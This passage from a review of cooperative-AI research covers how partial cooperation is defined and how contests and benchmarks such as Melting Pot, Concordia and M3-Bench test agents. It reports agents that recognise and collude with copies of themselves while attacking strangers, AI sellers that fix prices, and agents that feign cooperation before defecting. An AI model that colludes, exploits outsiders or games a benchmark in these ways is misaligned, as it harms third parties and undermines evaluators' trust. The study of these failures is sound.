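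Researchers could estimate d without mentioning fishing or the prisoner's dilemma, by offering the agent a choice between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. This would avoid some of the problems with famous games. But researchers can't use d to predict whether an agent will cooperate until they know the payoffs. If defecting against a cooperator earned 9 instead of 5, d would have to be at least 0.75 for the agent to cooperate, so a family with a d of 0.6 should cooperate in the original game and defect in this one.

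This points to the best reply to Tilli, that her programme still needs games or other shared scenarios, because researchers can't learn how a property affects interactions without observing some. Her own example of such an effect is that agents manage shared resources more sustainably if they ask "What if everybody does that?" That result comes from a simulated tragedy of the commons, the kind of experiment she thinks tells us too little by itself.

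Tilli partly concedes this. If researchers define an important property badly, or miss it altogether, she says, their earlier work might become obsolete. Scenarios would then be useful for checking whether agents with certain properties behave as predicted. Her argument is a good reason not to treat a score in one simple game as a measure of cooperativeness. It isn't a reason to avoid shared terms, since she proposes 27 of them in her list.

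### Tests that leave people out

Many tests of cooperation have no people in them. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in an ICML position paper, *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, that such tests steer developers towards replacing people. Researchers usually consider a problem solved when a machine working alone outperforms a human. If benchmarks guide what developers build, this standard encourages machines that do people's tasks for them.

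Kulveit and colleagues argue partly from economics. Technologies that complement workers tend to make them more productive and can raise their wages, whereas technologies that replace them can lower wages and increase inequality. Testing AI systems on their own also misses skills that a human partner would value, such as asking clarifying questions, admitting uncertainty and helping people learn. Kulveit and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues' finding that a more accurate AI can make a human-AI team less effective, because people find it hard to predict what the AI will do.

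They would rather test the person and the AI as a team. Their measures fall into three groups:

- **Results:** the quality and originality of the work, the time and resources it takes, and how well performance holds up when conditions change
- **Effects on the person:** satisfaction, learning, mental effort, sense of control, and whether the person relies on the AI only when that makes sense
- **Working together:** the time that communication takes, shared understanding, adaptation to the partner's needs, and recovery from mistakes

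A proposed first benchmark would give software developers real problems from open-source projects. Researchers would compare people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people and AI working at different times. They would record how many problems each group solved and how quickly, and how often people were right to accept or overrule the AI's suggestions. They would also test the developers without AI before and after the session, to see whether working with it had made them better programmers.

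Tests with people are expensive, and recruiting participants takes far longer than running a program. People also vary in how well they work with AI, so a good score may owe more to the participants than to the system. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore use tests of AI alone for quick screening, simulated people for intermediate tests, and real participants mainly for systems close to deployment. They also want shared platforms to make studies with people cheaper. Their proposal is compatible with standard tests, but it would be harder to carry out if a common test became established without people in it.

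A stronger reply is that benchmarks may have little to do with whether companies replace workers. A company that can save money by automating a job has a reason to do so whatever researchers measure. Kulveit and colleagues offer economic theory and a plausible mechanism, but no estimate of how much benchmarks affect what developers build. They also report that Anthropic's automatic classification of how people use its models labels 52 per cent of tasks as augmenting people, up from 47 per cent in 2025. The share rose while most benchmarks still tested AI alone, though the data cover only one company and a short period.

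Kulveit and colleagues define a team as people and AI working towards a common objective, which creates a further problem for partially cooperative agents. In the salary negotiation described earlier, a candidate might feel satisfied and in control while the employer's AI hiring manager talks them into a later start without extra pay. The measures of satisfaction and control would count this as a success. A test with mixed motives would have to compare the candidate's deal with other available deals, and check whether the candidate was right to trust the AI.

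### Cooperation at somebody else's expense

Cooperation between some people can harm others. Besides the risks of collusion and threats mentioned earlier, Dafoe and colleagues warn that agents that are good at cooperating may exclude outsiders. A test that rewards cooperation could therefore reward harmful behaviour.

Suppose two AI agents sell the same product, which costs them 6 dollars per unit. They have 100 customers, of whom 80 would pay up to 12 dollars and 20 would pay up to 9. Each agent can charge 8 or 10 dollars. Customers buy one unit each from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are the same. The table shows what everyone gains in dollars. The customers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay.

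| | Both charge 8 | Both charge 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Sellers' joint profit** | 200 | 320 |
| **Customers' gain** | 340 | 160 |
| **Total** | 540 | 480 |

The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma. If both charge 10 dollars, each earns 160 dollars. If only one cuts its price to 8, it earns 200 and the other earns nothing. If both cut, each earns 100. A benchmark that measured only the two agents' earnings would score price-fixing as successful cooperation and price competition as a failure. Yet price-fixing costs the customers 180 dollars and gains the sellers only 120.

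Coercion can also get a perfect score. In the fishing game, suppose one family threatens to take all it can every season unless the other pays it 1 per season. If the threat is credible, the other family does better by paying, since it keeps 2 instead of earning 1 from mutual defection. The first family then gets 4, and their joint earnings are still 6, the same as if they had cooperated without a threat.

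The best reply is to improve the scoring. If the price test includes the customers, price competition gets the higher score. This doesn't solve the fishing case, where the total is the same with or without the threat, so a test should also report how the parties divided the gains and whether anyone used threats. Designers would need shared terms to do this consistently, which supports some early agreement. But they would also have to decide whose losses count, and a test can't include everyone a deployed agent might affect.

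Dafoe and colleagues hypothesise that widely shared cooperative skill does more good than harm. The price example also shows why this hypothesis needs evidence from outside the cooperating group. Until that evidence exists, a single cooperation score seems like a poor target for developers.

### Fields that already exist

A pluralist might say that no new field is needed. Researchers in multi-agent systems already build agents that share an environment, game theorists study their incentives, and specialists in human-computer interaction study how people use software. These groups can borrow from one another when they need to, as Kraus did in the 1990s when she adapted bargaining theory for computer agents.

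Kulveit and colleagues answer a narrower version of this objection, that testing people with AI "is just HCI" (human-computer interaction), though they don't attribute it to anyone. They agree that HCI has reliable ways to measure trust, mental effort and shared awareness. But these rely on surveys, trained observers or asking people to think aloud, which would be impractical for a public benchmark with hundreds of remote and often anonymous entries. Researchers would need a measure they could calculate from records of the interaction, and they would have to show that it measured trust before training an AI to increase it.

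This shows a gap in existing methods, but specialists in human-computer interaction could fill it without joining a new field. Dafoe and colleagues would reply that these specialists are less likely to fill it if they rarely talk to the people who build the agents.

### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

- **Measurement:** Can a single score cover an agent's motives, its skills and its effects on outsiders, or does each need its own measure?
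- **Validity:** Do agents score well on existing benchmarks because they are cooperative, or because they reason well, recognise the test or respond to its wording?
- **Transfer to people:** Do agents that cooperate well with artificial partners or simulated people also do so with real people, especially when their interests conflict?
- **The value of organisation:** Have common terms, contests and institutions led to work that existing fields would not have produced, and is it worth the risk of steering researchers towards poor tests?

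## Defining and measuring partial cooperation

Before researchers can score an agent's cooperation, they have to decide what to measure. This could be how far the agent's situation gives it reasons to work with its partner, how much it cares about the partner, or how good it is at finding outcomes that suit both. People use "partial cooperation" for all of these, even though an agent can have a lot of one and none of another.

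### One word with several definitions

Nandi and Eliott (2025), in *Cooperation as a Black Box*, looked at how researchers use "cooperation" and "coordination" when they write about systems of several agents. They picked examples and didn't survey the field systematically, but the definitions they found are far apart:

- For Tan, writing in 1993, agents cooperate when they share information, past experience or what they have learned.
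- Work on "fully cooperative" systems, such as Boutilier's, assumes that all the agents have the same payoffs.
- Huhns and Stephens treat cooperation as one kind of coordination, which takes place between agents that aren't opponents. They call coordination between competitive or self-interested agents negotiation.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, even an agent that follows a fixed rule "cooperates" whenever it makes the cooperative move.

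Suppose a job candidate and an AI hiring manager, both self-interested, trade a later starting date for a higher salary. Huhns and Stephens would call this negotiation. It doesn't count as cooperation under Boutilier's test because the two have different payoffs, and whether it counts under Tan's depends on how much they told each other. If cooperation means reaching an outcome that benefits both parties, the trade clearly counts.

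Nandi and Eliott worry mainly about what observers infer from the word "cooperative". Robots that harvest a field without colliding look like good teammates, but each may only be following a fixed path. A farmer who hears that they are cooperative might expect them to help a robot that has broken down, though nothing in their software would make them do so. Nandi and Eliott think people who see coordination go on to assume cooperation, and then good morals.

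They trace the problem to three causes. Researchers use the two words interchangeably, a word's meaning shifts between a system's design and its evaluation, and meanings differ between subfields. The last two causes overlap a good deal.

Nandi and Eliott's diagnostic framework, the Misalignment Mosaic, gives designers four problems of meaning to check for. Researchers may use terms inconsistently, and observers may interpret the same behaviour differently. A careful idea may lose detail when implemented in software, which Nandi and Eliott call "concept-to-code decay". Finally, people may treat the label "cooperative" as a moral endorsement.

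Concept-to-code decay is probably the most useful of these for test writers. For example, if a firm wants a hiring agent to cooperate with candidates, its programmers may turn this into "reach an agreement", and its testers may count agreements. An agent that bullies every candidate into accepting the lowest salary would then get a perfect score.

The framework is a conceptual argument, and Nandi and Eliott offer no case in which confused terms made a system fail. They do cite a study by Langer and colleagues showing that the choice of term can bias how people judge an algorithm. They decline to define cooperation themselves, and instead call for researchers from several disciplines to build a standard set of terms. Two researchers could therefore use all four parts of the Mosaic to find exactly where they disagree and still have no way to settle the disagreement.

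People inside the field have the same trouble. In a personal post, *Cooperative AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation staff member recalls finding six descriptions of the subject while preparing for the job interview. Some were about building agents with certain abilities, others about helping people and machines improve their joint welfare. The foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, part of its introductory course, calls a formal definition of a cooperative agent "an ongoing area of research" and asks students to attempt one.

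### Situation, motive and skill

A single definition of "cooperative" therefore seems unlikely soon, but its parts are easier to define. The hiring experiment by Cohen and colleagues is a convenient example because they published the points for every possible deal. The salary points are the same in both versions.

| Salary in dollars | 100,000 | 105,000 | 110,000 | 115,000 | 120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
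| **Manager** | 6,000 | 4,500 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 0 |
| **Candidate** | 0 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 4,500 | 6,000 |

The versions differ only in how much the candidate cares about the starting date.

| Starting date | June 1 | June 15 | July 1 | July 15 | August 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Manager, both versions** | 0 | 600 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 2,400 |
| **Candidate, low stakes** | 800 | 600 | 400 | 200 | 0 |
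| **Candidate, high stakes** | 2,400 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 600 | 0 |

In the low-stakes version, agreeing on June 15 and $110,000 would give each side 3,600 points. If they switch to August 1 and $115,000 before settling, the manager gets 3,900 and the candidate 4,500, so both gain. In the high-stakes version, the same switch also takes the manager from 3,600 to 3,900, but the candidate drops from 4,800 to 4,500.

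In the low-stakes version, 8 of the 25 possible deals leave room for both sides to do better. All 8 start in June and pay less than $120,000. In the high-stakes version, where the total is fixed, none of the 25 deals leaves such room. These counts describe the situation and would be the same whoever was negotiating.

Neither side has to care about the other to accept the switch to August, but they do have to find it. Cohen and colleagues told both sides to keep their points secret, so each has to work out from the conversation that the date matters more to the manager. Two negotiators who want to cooperate but lack this skill could easily agree on June 15 and 110,000 dollars, which looks fair at 3,600 points each, and never learn that both could have scored higher.

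The Foundation's course has an example of skill without much concern for the partner. Two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If they go together, the one who gets the preferred concert scores 2 and the other scores 1. If they split up, both score 0. If the Bach lover learns by trial and reward, the Stravinsky lover can choose Stravinsky every time, so that the Bach lover is never rewarded for choosing Bach and learns to give in. Researchers call this opponent shaping. A test that counted only successful meetings would then give the friends a perfect score, although the Stravinsky lover always scores twice as much as the Bach lover.

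### A weight on the partner's payoff

The simplest way to describe concern for others is to suppose that an agent values an outcome at

own payoff + *w* × partner's payoff.

If *w* is 0, the agent is selfish. If *w* is 1, it values a point for its partner as much as a point for itself, and if *w* is negative, it is spiteful.

In the two-family fishing game, a family earns 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 5 if it alone defects and 0 if it alone cooperates. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* to the agent and defecting is worth 5, so the agent cooperates only if *w* is more than 2/3. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*, so the agent cooperates if *w* is more than 1/4.

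Cooperating with a defector requires less concern for the partner than cooperating with a cooperator, because the agent gives up less and the partner gains more. Cooperation lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4 when the partner defects, compared with 2 and 3 when the partner cooperates.

An agent with a *w* between 1/4 and 2/3 therefore cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators. If both families have a *w* of 1/2, they value the outcomes as follows.

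| | Second family cooperates | Second family defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First family cooperates** | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 5 |
| **First family defects** | 5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

The game is now Chicken rather than a prisoner's dilemma, so each family wants to do the opposite of the other. In two of the equilibria, one family holds back while the other takes all it can. Their actual earnings are then 0 and 5, so moderate concern on both sides can produce a very unequal result. In a third equilibrium, each family cooperates with probability two-thirds.

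Cooperation changes at thresholds of *w* rather than in proportion to it. Both families still defect when *w* rises from 0 to 0.2. Between 1/4 and 2/3, the result depends on which equilibrium they reach, and above 2/3 both always cooperate.

This makes it hard to infer concern from a cooperation rate. Suppose a benchmark pairs an agent for ten seasons with a partner that always cooperates, then for another ten with one that always defects. An agent with a *w* of 1/2 cooperates in 10 of the 20 seasons, all of them with the defector. Tit-for-tat cooperates in 11, ten with the cooperator and one with the defector. The two agents have almost the same cooperation rate, although they treat their partners in nearly opposite ways.

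In some situations, an agent's choices don't reveal its concern for the other party. In the high-stakes hiring negotiation, every point the candidate gives up is one the manager gains, so a candidate with any *w* below 1 ranks the deals exactly as a selfish one would. In the low-stakes version, a later start costs the candidate 200 points per step and gives the manager 600, so a candidate with a *w* above 1/3 would rather start in August, even at the same salary. A researcher who ran only the high-stakes version could not tell a candidate with a *w* of 1/2 from a selfish one, however many negotiations they observed.

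Psychologists have a related measure called social value orientation, which they often express as an angle. In its usual form, an agent at angle θ values an outcome at

cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × partner's payoff.

For an agent that gives its own payoff some positive weight, *w* is tan θ. A selfish agent is at 0 degrees and one that weighs both payoffs equally is at 45. The two thresholds in the fishing game are about 14 and 34 degrees. An angle can also describe an agent that cares only about its partner (90 degrees), for which *w* would be infinite. Otherwise the angle has the same problems as *w*, and an agent at 27 degrees still defects against cooperators.

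### How much concern a game demands

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, ask how much concern the players would need before the best joint outcome became stable. They suppose that each player values an outcome at

own payoff + α × the total payoff of all players.

The selfishness level of a game is the smallest α at which some equilibrium without random choices also has the highest possible total. If only one outcome has the highest total, the level is easy to calculate. For each way one player could gain by abandoning that outcome, the player's gain is divided by the fall in the total, and the largest result is the selfishness level.

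In the fishing game, a family that abandons mutual cooperation gains 2 and lowers the total from 6 to 5, so the level is 2. This matches the earlier threshold for cooperating with a cooperator. The total includes the player's own payoff, so an α of 2 multiplies that payoff by 3 and the partner's by 2, which is equivalent to a *w* of 2/3.

Other researchers have expressed the same idea in different ways, and Apt and Schäfer prove exact conversions between four versions of it. The table applies these conversions to the point where mutual cooperation becomes stable in the fishing game.

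| What each player maximises | Value needed |
|---|---|
| Own payoff + α × total payoff | α = 2 |
| (1 − β) × own payoff + β × average payoff | β = 0.8 |
| (1 − γ) × own payoff + γ × total payoff | γ = 0.67 |
| (1 − δ) × own payoff + δ × partner's payoff | δ = 0.4 |

All four rows describe an equally caring player. If a paper reported an "altruism level" of 0.4 without giving the formula, readers couldn't tell whether the agents cared enough to sustain cooperation (as in the last row) or not (as in the other three).

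The selfishness level captures two tendencies that, according to Apt and Schäfer, experimental economists have observed. Suppose people can pay into a common fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally among everyone in the group. The level is 0.5 for four people and 0.8 for ten, so the temptation to pay nothing grows with the group. If the fund triples the money instead, the level for four people falls to 0.125, so the temptation shrinks as the return rises.

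But the level doesn't measure how far the players' interests agree, since games at opposite extremes of agreement can both score 0. A game of common interest scores 0 because the outcome that everyone likes best is already an equilibrium. A game with a fixed total payoff also scores 0 if it has an equilibrium, because every outcome has the highest possible total.

The level also depends heavily on which moves the designer allows. In the earlier example, the two AI sellers each earn 160 dollars if both charge 10. A seller that cuts its price to 8 gains 40 dollars while the sellers' total falls by 120, so the level is 1/3. If the sellers can also charge 9.99, one that undercuts by a cent gains 159.20 dollars and lowers the total by only 80 cents, so the level rises to 199. Apt and Schäfer find that the level is infinite in one standard model of price competition.

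A low level isn't always good news either, since the best joint outcome for these two players is price-fixing.

Finally, the level is meaningful only if one player's points are comparable with another's. Apt and Schäfer show that it stays the same if every player's payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number or increased by the same amount. It can change a lot if only one player's payoffs change. Suppose a researcher doubles the second family's payoffs in the fishing game. If that family were selfish, it would still make the same choices. But the highest total is now 10, which the families reach when the first holds back and the second takes all it can, and the level falls from 2 to 1/7. The weight *w* has the same weakness, since it expresses the value of the partner's points in terms of the agent's own.

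### A limit on losses

In many jobs people help the organisation until they have to give up too much. A factory worker may take an unpopular shift for the good of the factory, but not every weekend. *Partial Cooperation in Multi-agent Local Search* (Grubshtein, Zivan and Meisels, 2012) models this with a limit on the loss an agent accepts.

They study distributed constraint problems, in which each agent chooses one of several options, such as a shift, and the costs depend on how the choices fit together. In their version, the same combination can cost one agent more than another. The shared aim is to find the combination with the lowest total cost. Each agent *i* starts from a baseline μᵢ, the cost it would bear if all the agents acted in their own interest. It accepts an outcome if

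its cost ≤ μᵢ + λᵢ,

where λᵢ is the most it is willing to lose compared with the baseline. If λ is 0 for everyone, nobody may end up worse off than without cooperation. Zivan, Grubshtein and colleagues (2012), in *Partial Cooperation in Multi-agent Search*, call this "guaranteed personal benefit". If λ is large enough, the agents accept anything that lowers the total.

A limit and a weight can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose one worker accepts any loss up to 10 if it lowers the total cost, while another gives colleagues' costs a weight *w* of 1/2 relative to their own. If a new timetable raises the worker's own cost by 5 and saves their colleagues 6, the first worker would accept it, but the second would reject it because they value the colleagues' saving at only 3. If it raises the worker's own cost by 11 and saves their colleagues 1,000, the first would reject it and the second would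 readily accept it, since they value that saving at 500.

In *Socially Motivated Partial Cooperation in Multi-agent Local Search*, Ze'evi, Zivan and Lev found that agents in earlier algorithms used their willingness to cooperate only to rule out unacceptable solutions. Within those limits, the agents pursued their own gains and ignored the harm they did to others. The researchers therefore had agents tell their neighbours which choices they preferred, and gave each agent a set of weights for its own and its neighbours' preferences. These agents still have a limit on what they will accept, so describing them requires both the limit and the weights.

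They also redefined λ as a fraction of the baseline, so an agent accepts a cost of up to μ × (1 + λ). With a baseline of 100 and a λ of 0.4, an agent accepts a cost of up to 140 under this rule and up to 100.4 under the 2012 definition. The 2012 experiments may already have treated λ as a fraction. Grubshtein and colleagues set λ to 0.4 and 0.8 in problems where single costs ran up to 99, and some algorithms did better at the higher value. If λ had been added to the baseline, such a small change should hardly have affected the results.

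Ze’evi and colleagues also let the limit change, because people respond to changes in their wealth and to who caused them. Suppose an agent has a baseline cost of 100 and a λ of 0.2, so it accepts costs of up to 120. Its current cost then falls from 100 to 88. If its limit is fixed, the agent is now willing to lose 32 instead of 20. A second type of agent keeps every gain for itself by lowering its limit to 108, so it is still willing to lose only 20. A third type, modelled on reciprocal altruism, is willing to lose 32 if a neighbour's action caused the gain and 20 if its own action did.

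A single score would miss this third type. Researchers would rate it as more generous if they observed it after a neighbour had helped it than if they observed it after the neighbour had acted in its own interest, and both ratings would be accurate for the behaviour observed.

### Equal willingness, different results

The work on loss limits also offers a way to study skill separately. Grubshtein and colleagues gave 100 agents the same λ and changed only how they searched for a solution. Each agent had ten options, and the results are averages over 50 random problems. In one set of problems, which linked pairs of agents at random, two new methods designed with the limits in mind reached much lower total costs than four older ones when λ was 0.4 or 0.8.

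The agents were equally willing to cooperate throughout, but no method performed best in every setting. When every agent had exactly five neighbours and λ was 0.8, the best results came from MGM2, an older method that ignored the limits as it searched. More outcomes were acceptable to everyone in these problems, so a method that explored widely was likely to find a good one.

Zivan and colleagues found that the search rules also affect the results. In one version of their algorithm, agents could reject any finished solution. In another, they had to be ready to accept any outcome their choices might lead to, which made them cautious. With the same λ, the agents that could reject solutions found lower-cost ones. A third version let agents ignore outcomes they thought unlikely, and its results were closer to those of the first version.

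A measure of skill has to specify the task and the rules. *Cooperative AI* favours a definition of cooperative intelligence much like the one behind the Concordia contest, but refers to social welfare instead of mutual gains. The post also warns that the skills involved are useful for deception and extortion, so a high score would be weak evidence of how an agent will use them.

### Terms that could be standard now

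Researchers could agree today to describe any situation with known payoffs by listing its possible outcomes and reporting how many leave room for every party to gain. In the hiring experiment, that number is 8 out of 25 in one version and none in the other, which is more informative than calling both versions "imperfectly cooperative". For large games, researchers would have to estimate the number from a sample.

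Researchers could also agree on a formula for concern. The weight *w* is the easiest to read because it directly gives the value of a partner's point. The risk of locking in a poor choice, which worries critics of early standards, is small when exact conversions exist. If the field later preferred α or an angle, anyone could convert the old results. Papers would also need to state the units of each party's payoffs, and those that use a loss limit would need to give the baseline and say whether λ is an amount or a fraction.

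Estimating *w* from behaviour is much less ready for use. A researcher could narrow it down by offering an agent choices with many different costs and benefits, but only if the agent has a stable weight. Tit-for-tat doesn't, and neither do agents whose generosity depends on who helped them. For now, publishing what the agent did with each partner would be safer than converting its choices into one number.

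The term "cooperative agent" isn't ready for standard use either, and authors often don't need it. They can instead state that their agents had identical payoffs, or that the agents shared information, which gives readers less reason to assume anything about the agents' morals.

Even the terms that are ready for use work best in the laboratory. When an AI sales agent deals with a customer, there is no table of points to set the value of each outcome, so somebody has to judge what a suitable laptop or an hour of the customer's time is worth. The seller may judge this differently from the customer, and could describe a sale as a mutual gain when the customer would call it a bad deal.

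## Testing agents with partners they have not met

A hiring agent that practised with a simulated candidate who always takes the second offer would learn to make a terrible first offer. It would then lose any real candidate who walked out in response. A test of whether agents can cooperate in general therefore needs unfamiliar partners, ones the agent did not meet in training or development. Two contests, Melting Pot in 2023 and Concordia in 2024, used such partners. Their results and those of three newer benchmarks help show how far such tests measure cooperation rather than something else.

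### How Melting Pot works

Melting Pot is a set of game-like environments for reinforcement-learning agents. Each test, called a scenario, combines one environment with a particular mix of focal agents and background players. A research team trains the focal agents, which are the ones under test, in that environment. The organisers supply the background players, which the focal agents never meet in training.

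Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, describe the four worlds in the 2023 contest:

- **Clean Up** (7 players): Players eat apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river.
- **Allelopathic Harvest** (16 players): Berries ripen faster if most of them are the same colour, but players disagree about which colour to plant.
- **Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena** (8 players): Players collect tokens for cooperating or defecting, then play a prisoner's dilemma with whoever they meet.
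- **Territory: Rooms** (9 players): Players earn rewards by claiming walls, and can zap their rivals out of the game.

The organisers train the background players, or bots, by rewarding the behaviour they want. They can also combine several trained behaviours with a short script. For example, one bot in Clean Up cleans the river only when others are cleaning. In the prisoner's dilemma, some bots always cooperate, and others cooperate until another player defects against them once, then always defect. Before using a bot, the organisers watch it for 10 to 30 episodes and reject it if it doesn't behave as intended.

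Each scenario runs in either resident or visitor mode. In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority, and the scenario tests whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers join. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to fit in with the other players' conventions. A team doesn't know how many of its agents will take part, so it's risky to train some only to clean and others only to eat. If the organisers picked only a cleaner, it would do all the work and get little reward.

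The score is the average reward per focal agent, rescaled so that anything above 1.0 beats the best earlier method used as a baseline. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the organisers kept back 51 others for the final. The final used the same worlds the agents had trained in, so the contest tested whether agents could handle new partners but not new kinds of problem.

### A winner that attacked strangers

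More than 600 people entered the 2023 contest. In the development phase, 73 teams submitted agents, and 23 went on to the final, where 8 beat the best baseline. For ten days before the final, teams could see how their agents scored on 12 of the 51 hidden scenarios and adjust the agents, so the final was not a completely blind test.

The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each world instead of training its agents, and included ways for the agents to recognise each other. In Territory, the focal agents began by turning around and firing a harmless claiming beam in a fixed sequence. Any neighbour that didn't do the same had to be a background player, and the focal agents then tried to zap it. In one recorded episode, two focal agents killed the only background player and shared its land.

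In Clean Up, the winning agents lined up along a wall at the start. The two closest to the water became cleaners, and the rest only ate apples. When background players would clean if they saw a focal agent cleaning, the agents could prompt them by cleaning and then go back to eating.

In the fishing game from earlier sections, focal agents can raise their own score by cooperating with each other and defecting against strangers. Suppose three focal agents and one stranger each play one season with every other player, and the stranger always cooperates. If the focal agents also cooperate with everyone, all four players earn 9. If they defect against the stranger but still cooperate with each other, each earns 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 and the stranger earns nothing, so the total for all four players falls from 36 to 33.

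Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as an ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but their score left out social welfare. They found that teams with high scores often left the background players badly off, and that this was worst among teams with hand-written rules. They had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not accounted for people writing rules to exploit it.

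The top two teams had high averages, but they did very well in some worlds and very badly in others. In an analysis of eight teams' abilities, the winner came out worst on the prisoner's dilemma. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have ranked teams separately in each world, varied the hidden scenarios more, and used more than one measure of welfare.

They also suggest reporting what the background players earn, which would have exposed the winning strategy in Territory. But some of the background players in that world are aggressors, and an agent that defends itself against one will probably reduce the aggressor's earnings. A fair measure would have to treat harm to a peaceful stranger differently from harm to an attacker.

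### From moving sprites to conversations

The Concordia contest kept Melting Pot's design, but its agents used language. Each agent describes its intended action in ordinary words. A game master, itself run by a language model, then determines what happens and tells each player what they can observe, much as a referee does in a tabletop role-playing game, and also calculates the scores.

The contest had five worlds, each with some common interest and some source of trouble.

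| World | What the players can gain together | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| **Pub Coordination** | An evening at the same pub | They prefer different pubs, and some close unexpectedly |
| **Haggling** | A deal on fruit | Each wants a better price |
| **Labor Collective Action** | Higher wages, if enough workers strike | A worker who doesn't strike still earns a wage |
| **State Formation** | An alliance against raiders | Two villages must agree on who does what, and satisfy their own people |
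| **Reality Show** | Good results in the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt | The temptations and fears in those games |

197 people took part, and 25 teams submitted final agents. The agents all used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which was small even then. The organisers rescaled the results so that 0 was the worst possible score in a scenario and 1 the best, and the average was 0.426. Only five agents did significantly better than a ready-made baseline called the rational agent, and many did worse.

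Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Agents did worse in scenarios labelled as requiring persuasion, following conventions, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour or coordination. Each label was associated with an expected score 10 to 20 percentage points lower. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* takes this as a sign that the scenarios test the intended skills.

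That is some evidence, and it helps that the organisers chose the labels before seeing any results. But there were only 14 hidden scenarios, and several labels each applied to only one of the five worlds. For example, only Reality Show had the label for following conventions, and only Pub Coordination had the one for coordination. If agents do badly in Reality Show, the cause could be the conventions, the arithmetic, or having to keep track of several games. A better check would remove the need for persuasion from one scenario and leave everything else unchanged.

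The scores also reflect how well Gemma 2 could follow a story. It sometimes produced nothing relevant, and contestants complained that agents said one thing and then did another. A newer model might score much higher without having a stronger tendency to cooperate.

### Did the best agents stay best?

The contest directly tests whether success carries over to new partners. The organisers ranked all the agents by how they did with the prepared characters, then had the top agents play each other in a final. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into a single number.

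| Agent | Rating with the prepared characters | Rating in the final |
|---|---|---|
| **taehun_cgcal** | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| **fluffyagent** | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| **hgyun_loss_aversion** | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| **SSCT_super_agent** | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| **Rational agent (baseline)** | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |
| **in2ai_megamind** | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |

Some of the changes in rank mean little. Only 24 points separated first and fourth place in the opening round, and on the usual Elo scale the leader would beat the fourth-placed agent only about 53 per cent of the time. The fall of in2ai_megamind from 111 points above the baseline to 26 below it is harder to dismiss. Its designers built it to choose among several "expert" personalities according to how its opponents behaved. Perhaps those personalities suited the organisers' characters better than they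 suited other contestants' agents.

The agents' ranks also depended on the ranking method. Three voting methods placed in2ai_megamind fourth in the final instead of last. The winner, taehun_cgcal, had ranked from second to thirteenth in the opening round, depending on the method. Its designers say it looks for common ground with the other players while considering its own profit.

Several contestants reported that their agents did much better on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones, which suggests overfitting. Two also tried something like the trick that had won the Melting Pot contest. Secret AIgent tried to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them, and Sherlock changed its strategy if it inferred that it had colluders. Neither did well this time, finishing 20th and 23rd of 26 by Elo. The contest still ranked agents by their own returns, so it relied on scenarios where an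 agent could do well only by cooperating.

### Scoring what agents think and say

An agent may cooperate for several rounds only because it is waiting for a good moment to cheat. To try to detect this, *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent separate scores for its actions and their results, the reasons it gives for its decisions, and its messages to other players. Rules determine the first score, while a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, judges the reasons and messages.

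The benchmark has 24 games, which range from single choices between two players to group dilemmas and games with hidden roles. Xie and colleagues tested 11 language models and 50 people. These are the results, out of 100, for some of them in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

| Player | Actions | Reasoning | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1** | 96 | 93 | 88 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 93 | 91 | 90 |
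| **GPT-5 pro** | 94 | 96 | 79 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale** | 92 | 97 | 72 |
| **People** | 86 | 82 | 89 |

The three scores produce different rankings. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a model designed to reason at length, has the best reasoning score in the table and the worst communication score. GPT-5 pro has a similar gap. A benchmark that scored only actions would rate these two models nearly equal to Claude Opus 4.5 and better than people, although people communicated much better than either model.

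Xie and colleagues also report that people are markedly more consistent across the three scores than models are. The averages only partly support this. For the hardest group of games, people's scores range from 77.5 to 84.7, a wider spread than Claude Opus 4.5's (84.7 to 86.8). Differences between the scores can cancel out when averaged across games, though, and in some games people look more consistent. In Kuhn poker, a very small card game, people score between 68 and 72, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scores 94 for reasoning and 50 for communication.

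But Kuhn poker isn't a mixed-motive game, since whatever one player wins the other loses. A player may have good reason to say little or to bluff, so a low communication score in this game is weak evidence of how the agent would treat a partner.

There are other reasons to be careful with the reasoning and communication scores. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the scores and was also one of the models scored. Xie and colleagues tried other judges and compared the scores with people's judgements. They say their main conclusions held, but accept that a judge's preferences may still affect the results. The reasons a model writes down may also differ from what produced its decision, and Xie and colleagues say they measure only the quality of the stated reasons. Measuring stated reasons is still useful if a model promises to cooperate and then defects, because anyone can see the contradiction.

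M3-Bench provides less evidence than the two contests about how agents behave with unfamiliar partners. It uses classic games, which the models' training data probably covers, and it doesn't reserve hidden partners for the final score.

### Failing without a conflict of interest

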